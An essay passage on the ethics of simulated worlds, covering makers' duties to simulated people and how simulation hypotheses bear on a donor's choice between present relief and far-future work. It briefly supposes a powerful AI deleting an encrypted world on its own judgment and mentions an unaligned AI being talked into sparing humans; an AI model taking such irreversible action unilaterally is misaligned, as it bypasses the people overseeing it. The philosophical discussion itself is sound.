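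Forum writers have debated what a powerful and well-meaning AI should do if it found an encrypted simulated world running and the key was lost. The people inside might be flourishing, or somebody might be torturing them.

One participant would replace the encrypted world, because encrypted computation is so inefficient that the same hardware could support many more happy people, and because the hidden world might be dreadful. Another replied that killing people is bad, and that people who already exist matter more than people who might replace them. This reply defeats the argument from efficiency, since a landlord may not kill his tenants to make room for happier ones. But it seems to me only partly right if the hidden people are miserable.

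The first participant also argued that secrecy is a bad sign. A decent society could offer some proof that its people were all right, so the most decent ones would. Those still hidden would then be worse on average, which would give the next most decent a reason to come forward, and so on until only the worst were hiding. The argument works only if societies know what outsiders want to see and the people inside had a choice, which the victims of a dictator who threw away the key did not.

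Secrecy can also have innocent reasons. *Secure homes for digital people* describes encrypted homes that could protect a digital person from whoever owns the hardware, and could pause when short of resources. Someone who remembers what owners can do to simulated people might well want one. The strongest protection currently slows a program by a factor of about ten billion.

The AI might avoid the dilemma by encrypting a caretaker program and running it inside the simulated world, where it could see the inhabitants and help them. Livengood once thought that anyone who could run an encrypted world could also add encrypted material to it. After more research, Livengood was no longer sure, because this seems to depend on the encryption scheme.

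If nobody can get into the simulation, the choice resembles the earlier one about the 900 and the 100. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the rest of each of the 1,000 hidden people's lives is worth 5 points, and a 10 per cent chance that the rest of each is worth −20. The expected total is again +2,500, and the total view and the suffering-focused view disagree as before. But here nobody can cure the people or offer them an exit if their lives turn out to be bad.

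Another participant objected to destroying worlds on a guess. If people discovered universes inside black holes, decided that most universes contain more pain than pleasure, and started destroying black holes, someone outside our universe could destroy us for the same reason. The objection is persuasive when the only evidence is a general theory about how lives tend to go, but less so if the AI finds records showing that the person who built the hidden world was a sadist.

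It would be better to leave the world running unless there is evidence of that kind. If there is, the AI should pause the world and keep the data in case somebody finds the key. Pausing would stop any torture as effectively as deletion. A maker who encrypts her own simulation and throws away the key has much less excuse, since she chose to make herself unable to help.

### When the simulation has served its purpose

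Bartle points out that a motive for creating a world differs from a motive for continuing to run it. A researcher may have all her results within a week, while the islanders in her simulation expect to live for decades.

Schwitzgebel and Garza don't excuse the owner of a humanlike robot who would rather spend its $10 monthly upkeep on a magazine subscription, just as they don't excuse the couple who kill their son. They think someone who creates such a being is responsible for supporting it, or at least for sending it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

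A duty to keep simulated people running could become expensive. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if we may not shut down emulated humans, we might end up with many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources and no longer help to refine the technology. In Schwitzgebel and Bakker's story, the first keeper of the simulated paradise spends the money for his own kidney treatment on saving it from a virus. Few people would say he had to. But he had also kept adding inhabitants until there were three million, without setting aside enough money to protect them.

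A maker who is short of money has choices that parents lack. She can slow the simulation down. Suppose the island costs $100,000 for each year that its people experience. If she runs it at a hundredth of normal speed, she pays about $1,000 a year, and they notice nothing. Each year they experience still costs $100,000 in total unless computers get cheaper, but it now takes a century to run, so the machine is more likely to fail and her heirs may lose interest. She could also pass the island to another host she has good reason to trust.

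Sandberg mentions moving people to a better simulation as a way to make up for a hard life. The maker would then have to choose which version of each person to move. A woman with Alzheimer's disease might be better off if the maker used a copy from before she fell ill, but an earlier copy might not remember her children, or might hold religious beliefs that she later gave up. Sandberg half-suggests resurrecting copies from every point in her life, which would leave the maker with many more people to look after.

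It is easier to plan for all this before the simulation starts. Mining companies often have to put up money for closing a mine before they open it, and a review board could ask the same of anyone who wants to simulate people. The fund would need to cover the lives of everyone the maker creates, including children born during the run.

The maker wouldn't necessarily have to support endless generations. The procreation asymmetry implies that she owes nothing to islanders who will never be conceived, so she could prevent further births and look after the living until they die. The total view gives her a reason to keep the island going as long as its people have good lives, though she might do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Ending births would be a serious loss to islanders who want children, and the last of them would grow old with nobody younger to care for them. She should ask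 the islanders first, and if they agree, she will have to provide that care herself.

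## Helping people now or the far future, if our own world may be simulated

People who ask when it is permissible for a maker to stop a simulated world might themselves live in one that someone else will stop. That possibility matters to a donor choosing between paying for a treatment that relieves severe pain this year and funding work that makes a vast, happy future slightly more likely.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the most important effects of our actions today are their effects on the far future. The usual reason is that so many people may live then. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a forum post, points out that someone who gives a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance to a future with 10⁵⁶ people should expect 10⁴⁰ future people on average. Relieving one patient's suffering looks negligible compared with helping that many people.

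Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that present suffering may not be negligible compared with the far future. He uses "future fanaticism" to mean the belief that it hardly matters in comparison, and says he probably held a similar belief for about seven years.

### One donor in a thousand worlds

Tomasik's argument starts from the idea that advanced civilisations may run many short simulations of planets like ours. Tomasik uses "copy" to mean anything whose decision-making exactly mirrors the donor's. Suppose the donor has one unsimulated copy and 999 simulated ones, each in a simulation of the whole Earth that ends within a century or two. Suppose also that relieving one patient has a value of 1.

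1. If she pays for the treatment, all 1,000 copies pay for it. A patient recovers in every world, and the total benefit is 1,000.
2. If she funds the far future, all 1,000 copies do that instead. In 999 worlds the far future never comes, so the money achieves nothing. In the unsimulated world it has some benefit, *B*.
3. Funding the far future is therefore better only if *B* is more than 1,000.

She gets the same answer if she thinks of herself as just one person who doesn't know which world she is in. Helping the far future then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing *B*, while helping now is certain to relieve one patient, so *B* again has to exceed 1,000.

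The two ways of thinking give different answers once she is unsure whether the copies exist. Suppose she is equally likely to have 999 simulated copies or none. If she thinks of herself as one person, her chance of being unsimulated is just over 50 per cent, so *B* only has to exceed about 2. But if she thinks of herself as choosing for every copy, paying for the treatment relieves 500.5 patients on average, so *B* has to exceed 500.5.

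Tomasik thinks a donor should choose for all her copies. She can't decide to give while they decide not to, just as two identical calculators given the same sum must show the same answer. Causal decision theorists reply that she should count only what her own gift causes, and it causes nothing in the other worlds. Philosophers have disagreed about cases like this for decades.

She might get back to the higher figure without settling that argument. Under the self-indication assumption, which the thesis *A stranger priority?* examines, your existence is evidence that many people are in your position. A donor who accepts it should think the world with 1,000 copies is 1,000 times more likely than the world with one. Her chance of being unsimulated is then only 2 in 1,001, and *B* must exceed 500.5 even if she counts only her own gift.

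The argument also depends on simulated patients having moral weight. If they feel nothing, 999 of the 1,000 treatments relieve nobody, and *B* only has to exceed 1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious, the expected number of patients relieved is 100.9.

However, most of the people in a vast future may be digital too, as Tomasik points out. If all of them are, the same doubt reduces the far-future benefit to a tenth of *B*, and *B* has to exceed 1,009. A donor can't dismiss simulated patients because they run on computers while counting 10⁴⁰ future people who would also run on computers. (These sums also assume that identical patients each count, which Kent doubts.)

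### Why the worlds would be short

A maker with enough computing power to simulate a million years of history could run one world for a million years or 10,000 worlds for a century each. If makers choose each option about equally often, nearly all the copies of any given century will be in short worlds. Long worlds also need more computing power per simulated year once their inhabitants build large computers, since simulating a planet-sized computer probably takes at least a planet-sized computer. Tomasik adds that a simulation of history drifts further from the original the longer it runs, and that researchers may be especially interested in the decades before a civilisation spreads into space.

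Turchin and colleagues expect the makers of a simulation to end it once it has served its purpose. A simulation of the arrival of powerful AI, for example, could stop soon after the AI arrived. They think nearly all the most likely kinds of simulation would end within hundreds of years, except those meant to resurrect the dead.

They also think that simulations within simulations would make our century unusually common. If people in a simulated 23rd century run a thousand simulations of the 22nd century, and people in each of those run a thousand simulations of the 21st, there are a million simulated 21st centuries. The nesting stops there because people in the 21st century can't yet run such simulations.

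All of this relies on guesses about whoever makes the simulations. A maker with plenty of computing power might run long histories and look at whichever part interested her. Tomasik agrees this is possible, but replies that people in those histories would probably run short simulations of their own. He adds that a civilisation can't simulate more far-future life than its computers can support, which limits how much long simulations can add. Suppose two of the 999 simulated worlds lasted long enough for far-future work to achieve a fifth of *B* in each. The far-future total would be 1.4 × *B*, and *B* would have to exceed about 714 instead of 1,000.

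### Worlds too small or too brief for either gift

The worlds also have to last long enough for the treatment to work. Schwitzgebel describes a simulation that began five minutes ago, will end in another five, and contains only you and your immediate surroundings. A donor in that world can't help anyone, now or later.

He argues that a substantial part of whatever chance we give to being simulated should go to worlds so small or brief that many of our ordinary beliefs are false. His main reason is that such worlds take fewer resources to simulate. The simulations people run today rarely include billions of separate individuals, and even climate models of the whole planet treat people as aggregates. Someone who wanted to simulate a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk might leave out North America, since hardly anyone in the room would check whether it existed.

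Chalmers replies that we should count people rather than worlds. If there are a million simulations of one person each and one simulation of a billion people, a randomly chosen simulated person is a thousand times more likely to be in the large one. Schwitzgebel objects that large simulations might require too many resources. Chalmers points out that the example already allows for this by having a million small simulations for every large one. The ratio would have to reach a billion to one before the small simulations held as many people as the large one. Chalmers still allows at least a one in ten chance that our world is small if it is simulated.

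The two philosophers' views are closer than they seem, because they disagree more about whether we are simulated at all. Schwitzgebel puts that chance at 0.1 to 1 per cent and reports that Chalmers puts it at 25 per cent or more. Even if Schwitzgebel thought that 90 per cent of simulated people were in small worlds, his estimate of our overall chance of being in one would be at most 0.9 per cent. Chalmers's would be at least 2.5 per cent.

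If some of the donor's simulated copies live in small worlds, helping distant people does less good by her calculation. Suppose 900 of her 999 copies live in worlds that contain only one town. If she and her copies all choose to treat a patient in the town, they relieve 1,000 people, but if they choose a patient on another continent, they relieve only 100. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, suggests that people who think they may be simulated might care less about the poor in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia may not exist in their world. Tomasik thinks this is a reason to give nearby people only slightly more weight because, like Chalmers, he doubts that crude stand-ins for the rest of the world would be convincing.

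Some kinds of help might also backfire in a simulation. One of Tomasik's examples is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. A world with fewer insects might need less computing power, and its makers might use the spare power to run more worlds with insects in them. Treating a patient's pain carries much less of this risk, since simulating a brain presumably takes about the same computing power whether or not it is in pain.

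### A small chance of shutdown every year

Saad gives a reason to discount the far future that doesn't involve copies. If the chance that somebody shuts our world down is a constant *r* each year, the chance that it is still running after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. The expected value of anything that would happen in year *t* is multiplied by the same factor.

| Yearly chance of shutdown | Still running after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
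|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A 1 in 1,000 risk each year that our world will end hardly affects the value of a treatment that works this year, but it makes a happy year 10,000 years from now almost worthless in expectation. If every year is equally good, the expected value of the whole future is only about 1,000 years' worth, even if it could otherwise have lasted a billion years.

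This discount is powerful, but its assumption of a constant risk is hard to defend. If there is a 10 per cent chance that we live in base reality, where nobody can switch us off, the chance that shutdown never comes is at least 10 per cent. The discount can therefore divide the value of the far future by at most ten, however far ahead we look.

Our survival is also evidence that we are safe. Suppose there is an even chance that we are simulated, and that simulated worlds have a 1 per cent risk of ending each year. Our risk starts at 0.5 per cent a year. If we survive for a century, the chance that we are simulated falls to about 27 per cent, and the yearly risk to about 0.27 per cent.

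A yearly shutdown risk weakens the case for far-future work, as Saad says, but it can't defeat that case unless we are nearly certain to be simulated. Tomasik's argument can weaken the case further because it includes the extra people a gift made now would help.

### Research that might bring the end closer

Saad thinks people in a simulated world may be able to influence the risk that its makers shut it down. The makers might do so because the world used too much computing power, became boring, produced a superintelligent AI or contained too much suffering. If so, a donor could do some good even in a simulated world by making it last longer, unless its makers have already fixed when it will end.

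Greene argues that two kinds of research could be especially dangerous. One is building our own ancestor simulations, because the computer that runs our world would also have to run every world we simulated, every world that people in those worlds simulated, and so on. Today's programmers usually stop a program that might use up a computer's resources.

Greene illustrates the risk with a computer scientist called Margaret, who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent an endless series of simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who chooses to run it and lets the others live out their lives. Margaret must decide whether to run it. If she chooses to, the original Margaret presumably did too, so she is almost certainly one of the millions of simulated Margarets and is about to end her own life. If she chooses not to, the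 original probably didn't run it either, so she is probably the original and could have run it safely.

Her reasoning keeps leading back to where it started, but Greene thinks she should leave the program alone. Even if seeing the results would be as good for her as dying would be bad, as he assumes, running the program is a bad bet because anyone who would run it is probably simulated. He applies the same caution to us. We can't be sure that any makers would end our world because we ran ancestor simulations, but losing it would be many times worse than the simulations would be good. We don't run an experiment that might destroy the world unless the chance of that is exceedingly small, and he thinks we can't be confident that it is for ancestor simulations.

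If Greene is right, the donor also has a reason to think she has fewer copies. Civilisations that reason like Margaret won't run ancestor simulations, which makes it more likely that she isn't simulated and that her far-future work will succeed.

The other dangerous research is testing whether we are simulated. In 2012 physicists at the University of Washington proposed looking for traces of a simulation's underlying grid in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such tests to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the physicists find nothing, they learn little, because a good simulation would hide the evidence. If they find the grid, history will depart from the course the makers wanted to study, and the makers may end the simulation.

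The danger could be serious even if the test is unlikely to end the simulation. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that we are in a historical simulation, a 1 per cent chance that the test would reveal this, and an even chance that the makers would then stop the simulation. The test would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, which is equivalent to 400,000 expected deaths.

But the even chance in that sum is probably too high. Makers who can edit memories could erase the discovery, and changing what a few physicists remember is probably too small an edit to spoil the makers' data. Turchin and colleagues describe an existing test that compared errors in computer memory above ground and in a shielded underground bunker. The bunker had far fewer errors, which suggests that they are caused by radiation in our own world rather than a fault in the makers' machine.

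### Whether base reality still matters more

A longtermist can accept that 999 of her 1,000 copies are simulated and still fund the far future. If *B* is around 10⁴⁰, dividing it by 1,000 makes no practical difference. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar as saying that a man who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon even if everybody else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because if he is right, his actions matter a great deal.

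Tomasik answers that a larger future would also contain more copies. A civilisation with twice as much computing power can run twice as many simulations of our century, so the benefits of far-future work and present help double together. He compares them with this formula:

*L*/*S* = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

*L* is the value of far-future work and *S* is the value of present help. *T* is how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience, for instance because future feelings may be more intense. *D* is a discount for the far future being harder to influence. *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two. *N* is the average amount of experience that a civilisation's computers will eventually produce, and *F* is the share of *N* that comes from simulating planets whose inhabitants are about to spread into space.

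*E*/*N* may be 10⁻³⁰ or less. If *F* is much larger than *E*/*N*, the formula is approximately *T* × *D* / *F*, and the size of the future no longer affects the answer.

Tomasik estimates *T* at 10⁴, *D* at 10⁻³ and *F* at 10⁻⁶. He chose a low *D* because we often can't tell whether a project will make the far future better or worse, and because later generations may undo what we achieve, though he allows that preventing extinction is less likely to be undone. With these figures, far-future work is still 10 million times better than helping people now. If nobody ever simulated planets like ours, *F* would be zero and far-future work would be about 10³¹ times better.

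His estimate of *F* is the least certain, and he says the true share could be close to 100 per cent or below 10⁻¹⁵. The table shows how many times better working on the far future is than helping people now, at different values of *F*. It gives results for Tomasik's own *T* and for a *T* of 1, which would mean that a year of future experience matters no more than a year of ours.

| Share of future experience spent simulating planets like ours | With Tomasik's *T* of 10,000 | With a *T* of 1 |
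|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² |

Helping people now wins only in the top right corner, where simulations are common and future feelings are no stronger than ours. *F* may also fall as civilisations get richer. If historians need only a million runs of the 21st century, giving them a thousand times more computers won't make them run a billion, so the size of the future would matter again. Tomasik replies that a few civilisations might value such simulations for their own sake and keep adding more, so he doubts that *F* would fall below about 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. But far-future work wins easily at those values.

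In *Summary*, an account of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, Riley Harris notes that the simulation argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. This is a good reason to doubt that we are simulated, but it weakens Tomasik's conclusion less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that *F* is zero and a 1 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. Its average is then 1 in 10,000, and with Tomasik's other figures the far future's lead is about 100,000, far below 10³¹, because the small chance of a huge number of copies dominates the average. For a donor who counts only what her own gift causes, nearly the whole lead of 10³¹ remains.

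Both sides therefore rely on small chances of enormous numbers, as in Pascal's mugging. A donor who ignores a tiny chance of 10⁵⁶ future people should also ignore a tiny chance of 10²⁰ copies of herself. She would then only have to ask which charity does more good for people she has some reason to expect.

### If the makers reward good conduct

Matolcsi's simulators would give planets in their own world to an AI that spared its humans. If our simulators have a similar plan for us, a simulated donor could affect the outside world after all. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they reward people who protect the far future, and that the reward is worth 10,000 treatments. That adds the equivalent of 10 treatments to the value of far-future work in each of the 999 simulated worlds. The total is 9,990, far more than the 1,000 patients she could have treated.

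But the makers might just as well reward people who relieve suffering now, and an equal chance of that would add 9,990 to the value of helping people now. Matolcsi's AI could read the terms offered to it in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, but nobody has published terms for donors. Greene says expecting our makers to reward us with paradise is, for now, similar to speculative theology.

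A donor might also help the makers by showing them how a civilisation like ours develops. Tomasik doubts that this should change the donor's choices. The makers would learn about as much from one choice as from another, and one world among a great many would add little to their knowledge. We also don't know whether the makers' aims are good.

### Splitting the difference

Tomasik favours a mixture of present help, far-future work and more research on the question, though he concedes that someone who simply maximised expected value would probably put most of her money into the far future. A donor may not have to choose between present help and far-future work, because some projects do both. In the earlier case with 1,000 copies, far-future work might have a benefit of 1,200, compared with 1,000 for treating patients now. A project to prevent pandemics might do 0.6 as much good as the treatment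 in every world, for a benefit of 600, and add 900 in the world that has a far future. Its total of 1,500 would be higher than that of either alternative.
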